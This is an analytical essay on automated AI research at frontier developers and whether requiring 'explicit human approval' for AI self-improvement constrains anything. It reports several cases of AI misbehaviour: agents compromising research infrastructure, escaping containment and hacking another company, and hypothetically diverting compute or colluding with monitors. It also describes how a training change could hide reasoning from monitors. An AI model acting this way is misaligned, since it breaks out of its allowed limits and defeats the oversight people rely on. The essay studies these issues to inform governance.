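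Anthropic had been more cautious in its public report in August, saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in the private version and added that it might plausibly exceed 2. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

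Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. It would have to go three times as fast if software supplied half of the earlier growth, or two and a half times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

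Software progress depends in turn on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and experiments get no extra computing power, software progress rises with the square root of labor. Labor then has to increase four to nine times for software progress to increase two to three times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that labor would have to increase perhaps ten times today.

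Much of this depends on the starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, the same arithmetic gives an initial labor increase of only about 2.1 to 2.6 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but METR has warned about this kind of self-report.

METR's findings bear on an older disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research was. Some observers expected full automation, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A doubling of the pace would be a large effect for a mundane tool, but METR's finding on autonomy is still consistent with the skeptics' view. One skeptic, the investor Ben Horowitz, said in October that models still failed to meet four conditions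 for building improved successors, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

### What people still decide

OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Favaro and Clark say people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. Each company is describing itself, and the evidence is better for some of these decisions than for others.

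There is some evidence that people still choose the goals. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is suggestive, but a one-sentence plan can determine a month of work, so a word count would miss much of the agents' influence.

Anthropic tested judgment more directly by selecting 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions came out ahead only about 20 percent of the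 time. AI may already be useful for catching researchers' mistakes, but these results are poor evidence that it could replace their judgment.

People also decide which results to trust, but AI now often sorts the successes from the failures first. Both companies used AI to judge whether their agents' work had succeeded, including for the success rates they published.

The best evidence that people control large training runs is that they have stopped some. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7 it restricted work on its Astra model because early tests suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

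In the week after the August restriction, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so the total for this kind of training hardly changed. OpenAI's managers could refuse one line of work, but the refusal did little to reduce the amount of research.

On release, OpenAI says that people decide whether to deploy a system, but it gives no comparable data on how they do so.

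### Directing, supervising, reviewing and signing off

A person can direct automated research by choosing what the AI works on, supervise it by following the work as it happens and being able to step in, or review it once it is done. A person can also sign off on the result, which allows it to take effect, without having directed, supervised or reviewed the work.

The evidence that people still direct the work is fairly good. Even in Anthropic's 800-hour safety project, people set the problem.

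People seem to be supervising AI less closely. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work to Claude and that they generally supervised it actively. Since then, staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. Anthropic attributes this to improvements in Claude, which is probably right, but staff would also intervene less if they had stopped paying attention. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, and nobody can follow four agents as closely as one.

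People review only a small part of what the agents do. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks agents' actions before they happen. It checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human. This monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behavior, so it doesn't show how many people read a research result before using it. Code review, where Anthropic's human reviewers are already a bottleneck, is a closer example of people checking work before it is used.

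The evidence on signing off is the most limited. OpenAI's July pause shows that somebody there could say no. But neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's essay names who approves a large training run or describes what that person reads first.

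## The argument that the approval clause forbids nothing

Because managers at frontier developers have chosen to automate research, a critic of the approval clause can argue as follows:

1. AI-driven improvement at frontier developers takes place in programs that managers set up and pay for.
2. Setting up and paying for a program is explicit human approval.
3. The clause names no approver, no standard that an approval must meet and no unit of approval (one change, one model or a whole program), so any approval will do.

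Therefore the clause forbids nothing that developers do or plan.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. It covers only what developers do, so an AI system that improved itself without its developer's knowledge would still break the rule.

The published evidence mostly fits the argument. Ginns and colleagues report that agent workdays per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold in five months, and someone had to agree to pay for that increase. At Anthropic, the most automated research is the work that Claude "leads". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that, by Anthropic's own definition, a human still "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" in this work. The technology site Stuff describes each cycle of improvement today as "in some way gated by human approval". Scientific American reported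 that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, which implies that continuing is a choice.

### Improvement that nobody set up

AI agents sometimes act outside their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. An agent acting this way could do AI research and improve a model without any manager having set up the work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this might happen, both of which an approval clause would forbid. An agent could use computing power meant for experiments for its own research, or it could compromise the development servers so that staff no longer know what code is running.

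Although no developer defends that kind of improvement, banning it would still give developers work to do. Clymer and colleagues recommend tools that detect unauthorized training runs and that work even when the agents try to subvert them, and a company without such tools can't know whether it is complying.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, has described a stage of AI adoption that is harder to classify. As Bodkin and colleagues report, Claude would start most of the agents at that stage, while people would "monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic one stage earlier and "pushing toward" this one. Managers would still have set up the program, but no person would have started the run that improved a model. The premise about managers would then be true of the program but not of that run, so the argument would depend on whether the clause requires approval for programs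 or for single runs.

### Whether a budget is an approval

The Beijing scientists wrote that copying and improving itself are things no system "should be able to" do without "explicit human approval and assistance". Several of these words make it hard to argue that approving a budget meets the condition.

A budget shows that a manager wanted automated research, but at best it implies approval of whatever the agents go on to change. The word "explicit" seems meant to exclude implied approval. In practice, a company could meet the requirement by adding a sentence to the budget that authorizes its agents to alter the next model's training, so only developers that left out such a sentence would be in breach.

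Bodkin and colleagues would not accept that added sentence either. They call approving AI-written output without understanding it "meaningless", and think an organization can adhere to the Beijing statement only if its people understand the output and take responsibility for it. That standard is sensible, but a developer could fairly point out that the signatories didn't write it down.

The words "and assistance" are a bigger obstacle to the argument. A manager who signs a budget and does nothing else has approved the work without helping with it. The signatories headed this red line "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", which also suggests that they wanted people to take part. They didn't say how much help is enough. Clymer and colleagues, writing about a different threshold, define "little human assistance" as no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could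 give. Researchers at frontier developers still contribute far more than that, so today's programs would probably meet the requirement. A future program that a few technicians could keep going might not, even with executives' approval. The developer might answer that supplying the computers is assistance, and a drafter who wanted the word to restrict anything would have to rule that out.

The sentence also limits what a system is *able* to do, whereas on power-seeking the signatories wrote that no system should "take actions" to increase its power unduly. They may not have weighed every verb at a two-day meeting, but the difference matters. Suppose a model could design and train its successor without anyone's consent, and its developer happens to approve every step. The model still breaks the rule, even if its work is approved afterwards, because it could have gone ahead without approval.

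A developer could try to comply by preventing agents from starting a training run until a person unlocks the computers. The system would then arguably be unable to improve itself without approval. The lock does less to make human assistance necessary, since unlocking a computer hardly contributes to research. On the strictest reading, the sentence forbids building any AI system that could do the whole job alone. That might rule out the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028, even though OpenAI intends people to supervise it. If so, the clause would forbid something a developer plans to build, and the argument's conclusion would be false.

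This reading may be too broad, though. In the comments on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed to research in which AI systems had already copied themselves. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of CeSIA and a lead organizer of the *Global Call*, replied that this showed copying was possible in principle, but that current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. If a demonstration in principle is enough, some models had crossed the half of the red line that covers copying before the campaign began. A government would probably be reluctant to adopt a rule that existing products break.

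People who repeat the Beijing sentence often drop one or more of these words. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study with 25 researchers, puts the sentence in quotation marks but leaves out "be able to" and "and assistance". *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* (Zeng, Guan and colleagues) drops "explicit". A text from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), uses similar language to describe a severe risk. It has "approval or permission", which mean nearly the same thing, where the Beijing statement has "approval and assistance".

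| Text | What it limits or warns of | Must approval be explicit? | Must people assist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Being able to improve | Yes | Yes |
| Clymer and colleagues | Being "able to" improve in one passage, being "allowed to" in another | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Improving | No | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit text | A capability or propensity to adapt autonomously | Yes | No |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, answers to questions | Developing or deploying systems "capable of" improving | Yes | No |
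| Field and colleagues | Improving | Yes | No |

The argument is strongest against the version of the approval clause in Field and colleagues' paper, which a single signed page would satisfy, and weaker against what the signatories wrote.

### Who approves, and by what standard

The Beijing sentence, taken alone, does not specify whose approval is required. Clymer and colleagues warn that someone could steal a developer's AI software and use it to build more powerful systems without hiring a skilled team. If the thief told the stolen software to improve itself, that instruction would count as explicit human approval.

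The signatories of the Beijing statement never said that a regulator must accept the approval, though the rest of the statement gives some support for that reading. Besides registration, they wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Without an explicit link between the regulator and the approval, a government might be able to block a model's release while the company alone decided whether AI could design it.

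They did ask for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them, so they evidently didn't consider the sentence a finished rule. A year later, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Several of them worked at the Safe AI Forum, which had hosted the Beijing meeting. To help clarify the criteria, they held a two-day workshop, where the 20 participants broadly agreed to recommend that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect misuse of computing power, tell governments about catastrophic risks and protect their software from theft. These measures are useful, but they don't establish who approves an improvement.

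Other proposals avoid this problem by making the exception depend on safeguards or means of control rather than a person's consent, so a company could not exempt its own program merely by approving it. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would forbid self-improving AI until the federal government has safeguards in place and would create criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). The Arms Control Association reported on a declaration by a group of Nobel laureates who wanted to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement (RSI) "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems".

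### The case for a thin clause

A thin clause is one that requires human approval and specifies nothing more about it. Such a clause could still have some use even if the argument succeeds against it.

One use of the clause is to set a default. It bars an AI system from improving itself unless somebody agrees, whereas without it the system may do so unless somebody objects. This matters most when nobody has thought about the question, for example when a small company leaves an agent running with permission to edit its own code. It would matter more if developers reached Cherny's later stage, where AI starts most of the work.

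A default also puts the burden on whoever departs from it. After an accident, the company would have to produce its approval, so an investigator would not have to show that the company had been careless about self-improvement. The document would identify someone to hold responsible. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people verify automated work more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. A thin clause would give up part of this benefit because the company could choose somebody junior to sign.

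A vague clause also has advantages. Field and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw problems in making them work. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A test score, for instance, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger. Another participant thought that any fixed threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A vague clause avoids both problems by leaving the decision to a person who knows the circumstances, as long as that person actually decides.

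Finally, governments that would reject a full ban might accept a weak approval clause. The *Global Call*'s organizers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". According to Segerie, at the UN Security Council in September 2025 China called it essential to keep AI under human control, and almost every country favored some red line. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, though Segerie didn't take this as a rejection of all international norms. Requiring a human to approve self-improvement is easy to reconcile with these positions, while an outright ban would require much more of governments. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in 2026, Axios called him the first prominent American politician to do so and said it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

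Segerie's experience with the *Global Call* shows how much wording can matter to a coalition. He said that including a specific red line in the main text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team was unsure how to word the lines. The organizers also decided not to center the text on "extinction", because most of the heads of state would not have signed. This supports the case for a thin clause only indirectly, since the organizers dealt with the problem by leaving self-improvement out of the main text.

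### A rule that everyone already meets

People may mistake a thin approval clause for protection. A government could announce that it had banned AI self-improvement, every developer could truthfully report that it complied, and legislators might then see less need for a stronger law. A post in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, Segerie's page on LessWrong, similarly calls the safety standards that companies publish "cheap talk", and so weak evidence of what a company will do when stopping would be against its interests. A pause is better evidence because the company gives something up. By that test, compliance with a thin clause would reveal almost nothing about a developer.

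David Manheim, another LessWrong writer, supports red lines "if, and only if, they have force behind them". He thinks drawing more of them without a path to enforcement is "at best unhelpful".

In the discussion of the *Global Call*, a commenter quoted an account of how the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons program immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which contained no verification measures. Former Soviet biologists later recalled intelligence officers telling them that the Americans were probably doing the same. Segerie answered that the organizers knew this history and had asked for enforcement and verification because of it. He also thought an international body that could inspect AI companies would help a great deal. But unlike the Soviet Union, which had to break the convention to expand its program, a developer under a thin approval clause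 could proceed without breaking any rule, and an inspector would find an approval on file.

Segerie also defended the red line on self-improvement as a way to stop the precursors of superintelligence. Another commenter in that discussion doubted this would work if the line applied only to fully autonomous improvement, because a human who is there "to rubber-stamp AI decisions" might not slow an intelligence explosion by much, "especially at very aggressive labs". The commenter wondered whether a rule could instead limit how autonomous a company's research may be, and whether even that would prevent superintelligence or only delay it. A limit on what AI systems can do, measured on long real-world tasks, might be better than a limit on research methods.

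Whether rubber-stamp approval slows a company down depends partly on how often the company needs it. If a manager spends ten minutes approving a program that runs for a month, the delay is about 0.02 percent of the running time. If agents make 1,000 changes a day and each needs a ten-minute approval, the company needs about 167 hours of approvers' time every day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Unless the company hired those people, the approvals would slow it down even if none were refused. The company would also have a strong reason to make approvals quicker or rarer. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once humans became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

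Stuff's article gives human approval as one reason improvement is still slow, which seems to contradict the commenter. But the article also mentions the long training period each cycle needs. If training accounts for most of the wait, much faster approvals would make little difference to the pace.

A thin clause is fairly easy to defend as a first step. Segerie described the *Global Call* as a first step, with finding the best red lines as the second. The Beijing sentence has not developed that way so far. The *Global Call*'s organizers weakened it and later joined a statement that omits it. Their newer demand for an independently verified safety threshold may be the second step, but it replaces the clause instead of adding detail to it.

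### What better drafting could repair

Better drafting can help most with the missing approver, standard and unit. A legislator can name an official, state what the official must find before approving, and decide whether each improvement step or each program needs a separate approval. These choices are difficult, but the idea of approval doesn't rule them out.

A drafter can also stop a budget from counting as approval by requiring a separate decision about each improvement. Keeping the words "and assistance" would help too, if the law defined how much of the work people must do. The phrase "should be able to" needs more care, because the law would have to specify whether a system complies if it is capable of improving itself but is blocked from doing so.

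Managers set up and pay for these programs because they want the results, so they will apply for whatever approval the law requires. Even a better-worded clause would therefore forbid only what the approver was willing to refuse.

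## What a human approval must establish

An approver who is willing to refuse a dangerous improvement will still approve it if they can't tell it is dangerous. For an approval to be meaningful, the approver needs the information, competence and time to judge the change, and the power to refuse it. They should also be independent of the people who gain from the change, and they must answer for the result.

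### Six conditions

Suppose AI agents at a frontier developer propose a flawed change to how the company trains its next model, and a good reviewer could find the flaw. The flaw can still get past an approver who lacks only one of these things.

A senior researcher might have a free week, no stake in the outcome and full power to say no, but receive an incomplete file. The file describes the change as a faster way to grade practice answers and omits that the change also alters a safety test, so the researcher approves something they would have refused. A company lawyer might read the complete file but be unable to tell that the new test is easier than the old one. An expert who could find the flaw in two days might get the file an hour before training starts.

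An approver can also find the flaw and refuse, and the head of research can then take the same file to a colleague who signs it. Overruling a refusal is sometimes right, because reviewers make mistakes, but whoever does so becomes the real approver and has to meet the same conditions. Removing the power to refuse may also make people less careful. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt they knew less, and felt less connected to the crash that followed, than overseers who had one.

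Independence matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is. Even a competent, honest reviewer may decide that a worrying test result is probably noise if their bonus depends on finishing the model this quarter.

Finally, the approver must be accountable for the decision. A consultant who meets every other condition and has a week for the review might still stop looking after finding nothing on the first day, if nobody will record their name or ask why they approved. But an approver who is blamed for accidents and never for delays has a reason to refuse useful changes.

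*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) has a shorter list of conditions. An overseer is effective if they have the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. A company employee who sincerely wants to do the job well could meet all four. But a regulator can't inspect intentions, so a law would probably have to require independence instead.

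### Consent, control and Article 14

The most familiar rules about meaningful agreement are medicine's rules on informed consent. A doctor has to explain the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient has to be capable of understanding this and free to refuse. A signed form is only evidence that this happened. The duty to explain alternatives also suits approvals of AI self-improvement, because an approver should know what the company would lose by waiting or by making a smaller change.

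Other parts of the comparison don't work. Patients accept risks to their own bodies and can decide for any reason, while an approver accepts risks for other people and owes them reasons. The patient can also rely on a surgeon who understands the operation, but there may be no one who understands a change designed by an AI.

The debate about autonomous weapons is closer to this problem. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over lethal force, so that people remain in charge of the decisions and responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may merely press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

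Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so it would have behaved differently if those had been different. One of their examples of a system that fails to do this is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

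A human approval is evidence that a change is safe only if the approver would have refused an unsafe one. If they would have signed anyway because the file was well organized and the scores had improved, their approval provides no evidence of safety.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible. People can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice, as drunk drivers are because they chose to drink. Managers who create a process in which reviewers can't understand what they sign could therefore be responsible for the outcome, even if the reviewers did their best. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think pilots should check in advance whether cockpit systems will let them do their duty. An approver should arguably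 do the same before accepting the job.

They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so under their account an approver could fully understand a reckless change and still approve it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in policing and border control. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, two people with the necessary "competence, training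 and authority" must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

This covers information, competence and the power to refuse fairly well. It doesn't mention the overseer's time or independence, or require the overseer to answer for the result. It concerns high-risk systems in use, so it would not govern a developer's decision to train a successor model. The high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 and August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

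Enforcement will be hard too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context of its use. An approver with 200 changes to sign in one afternoon can give in to automation bias despite being fully aware of it.

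### How well people check a machine's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment unusually close to the approver's task. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

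Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. They usually didn't know when they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have exposed the defect, but testing a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five other cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant.

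The results support the conditions on competence and time, though not conclusively. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is presumably repair time.

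A rough calculation shows how much a review of this quality would be worth. Suppose 10 percent of proposed changes are harmful, and that approvers refuse 39 percent of the harmful ones and none of the good ones. The share of approved changes that are harmful is then:

(0.10 × 0.61) / (0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90) ≈ 0.063

Approval would cut the harmful share from 10 percent to about 6.3 percent. This is useful, but most harmful changes would still go ahead. The 39 percent figure comes from short, low-stakes exercises, and a team of experts reviewing a major training change could well do better.

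People get worse at reviewing requests when they do it repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent, who had to approve each command and gradually stopped paying attention. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention.

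Hyrax, a software blog, reports more useful figures from an Anthropic test that included dangerous commands. People stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. By the calculation above, a 13.6 percent catch rate would leave 8.8 percent of approved changes harmful, which is barely better than no review.

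Anthropic's automated checker stopped 89 percent of the same commands. The company used its test results to justify letting software replace most of these approvals, and it benefits when customers leave its agents running longer. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer could reasonably ask why a human should approve routine steps at all. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. That difference matters when deciding how much each approval should cover.

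Medical studies show that supporting evidence can mislead as well as help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

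The researchers then looked at cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The samples were small, and the researchers didn't assign the convincing sources at random. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

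Human reviewers don't always defer to AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists were harmed by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists were harmed in a tenth of the cases where it erred. The overall rate was low largely because the AI was rarely wrong, and an approver can't assume the same accuracy for a new kind of change.

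*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-written changes submitted to software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of these changes received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. Human-written changes in the same projects were more likely to get direct human feedback. Frontier developers may well be stricter, but the study shows that a review recorded on a project page need not involve a person.

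The broadest criticism of human oversight, Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), predates most of this evidence. Green examined 41 policy documents and found seven that required oversight to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined the word precisely, but together they suggested that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it.

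Green argues that the evidence contradicts all three. People who can override an algorithm often do so for the worse, as when American judges detain defendants whom the software recommended releasing. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the algorithm's output. Green concludes that these policies give the public a false sense of security and shift blame from the leaders who adopt a system to the relatively powerless staff who operate it.

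If an engineer at an AI developer signs for a change that executives wanted and nobody could properly evaluate, the signature mainly protects the executives.

The rest applies less directly, because much of Green's evidence concerns officials making many quick decisions about individuals, while the approver of a new model may have weeks and a staff. Green also still leaves a role for human judgment, proposing that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in advance, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public review that justification. A developer could produce such evidence by planting known flaws in some proposals and measuring how many its approvers find.

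### When AI also writes the evidence

In most of these studies, a capable person could have found the error with enough effort, but an AI-designed change to a frontier model might be beyond any available reviewer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. Regulators already supervise people who know more than they do, but they can hire other experts to advise them. If no human expert understood a change, an approver would have to consult another AI.

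The choice of that AI matters because a model from the same company as the research model might share its blind spots or even collude with it. Under the scheme that Ginns and colleagues propose, a monitoring model from the same company would check every action, and a second model from a different provider would also have to approve any that weren't routine. This is a sensible precaution, though competitors' models could still share some weaknesses.

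AI-written work also lacks the author's explanation that human reviewers rely on. Programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that AI-written code comes without a design rationale and that there is no author to ask. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but that is more AI output for the approver to check.

An AI-written summary of the problems may not help much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of code. The developers found more minor problems than before, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. The reviews had drawn their attention to the places the AI flagged as important.

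Research reports have a similar weakness. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), audits for hidden flaws in AI-produced research were 53.7 percent accurate when they used only the finished paper. Guessing would presumably score about 50 percent, because the set of cases was balanced. Accuracy rose to 81.5 percent with records of how the AI had done the work. An approver who reads only the agents' report may therefore learn almost nothing about whether the research is sound.

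The records matter because many of the faults occur before anyone writes the report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found four in systems that automate research:

- choosing an unsuitable benchmark,
- letting test data leak into the work,
- misusing a measure of success,
- picking the best results after seeing them all.

A paper can look flawless after any of these. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warned that AI reviewers that read only the text can't detect even invented results. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, addressed this by combining expert human reviews with an audit of each paper against its source files. An approver would need roughly the same checks for an important change, and they take far longer than reading a summary.

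A developer could reply that nobody fully understands today's models either. Researchers can explain only parts of what a trained model's weights do. Requiring full understanding for approval would forbid ordinary development, including work that people did without AI.

The reply succeeds against a requirement of *full* understanding. Some supporters of a ban might accept that consequence, but the accounts above require less. Article 14 refers to "relevant" capacities and limitations, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for an understanding of capabilities and possible effects. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown what they do.

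Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI system doing automated AI research may itself propose a change, choose the tests, run them and write up the results. An approver therefore doesn't need a complete theory of the model, but does need some evidence that was beyond the influence of the system under review.

### A safety case for a successor model

To approve a whole new model, the approver would need a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and AI researchers have adapted the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the AI versions for often justifying a system after the developer has built it, whereas established practice considers hazards throughout the system's life. A developer should therefore write the first version before training begins.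 If the approver refuses only after training, the dangerous model already exists and somebody could steal or use it.

The case would first have to cover capability. The developer would predict what the successor will be able to do, especially in AI research and hacking, and compare the prediction with test results as training proceeds. A large gap in either direction would be a reason to stop, because it would show that the developer's understanding was wrong. The simplest safety argument is that a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have sketched such an argument for cyberattacks. This kind of argument gets weaker with each generation of models, and it poorly suits a model built to be better at AI research.

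The case would then need evidence of alignment, meaning that the model pursues what its developers intend. Good behavior in tests is limited evidence, since models can behave differently when tested. The developer could add evidence from the model's internal workings and from its conduct in ordinary use. If this still left serious doubt, the developer could argue for control instead, by showing that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. A separate team would have to test that claim by attacking the safeguards with a model of similar ability.

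On security, the developer would have to show that outsiders couldn't steal the weights and that the model couldn't copy itself elsewhere or obtain extra computing power. Without this, the rest of the case would cover only the developer's own use of the model, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

Replacing a model can be harder to reverse than it seems. Keeping the previous model and a copy of the old training code is simple, but if the successor has spent a month writing software, generating training data and designing experiments, the developer also has to identify and remove that work. A company should practice the whole reversal before it needs to. Steps that can't be undone, such as releasing the weights to the public, require stronger evidence beforehand.

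An approver also has to know how strong the evidence must be, because a developer can write a long and honest safety case for a model that is still too risky. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 policy paper, recommends concrete safety requirements for continued development. It also recommends that companies report whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Those reports should cover the decision to approve a successor model, because asking Claude whether to approve the next Claude creates a conflict of interest.

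### A worked example

Approving one change requires less, but the approver must still do more than read a summary. Suppose a developer's agents propose penalizing a model during post-training for writing out long reasoning before it answers. The agents report that a small test model trained with the penalty solves 3 percent more programming problems and uses 30 percent less computing power on each.

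The company's monitors read this written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and a model that learns to write less might leave out what the monitors need. The agents had no instruction to look for this effect, so their report doesn't mention it.

| Question for the approver | Evidence needed | Reason to refuse or wait |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly would change? | The old and new code, and the agents' plan from before they saw any results | The code does something the plan doesn't mention |
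| Is the improvement real? | A rerun by a separate team, on problems the agents never saw | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| How many versions did the agents try? | Complete records of all runs, including failures | The agents reported only their best run |
| What else does the change affect? | Safety tests and monitoring results, with and without the penalty | Monitors catch less misconduct |
| Will it work the same way in a large model? | Results from models of several sizes | The side effects grow with size |
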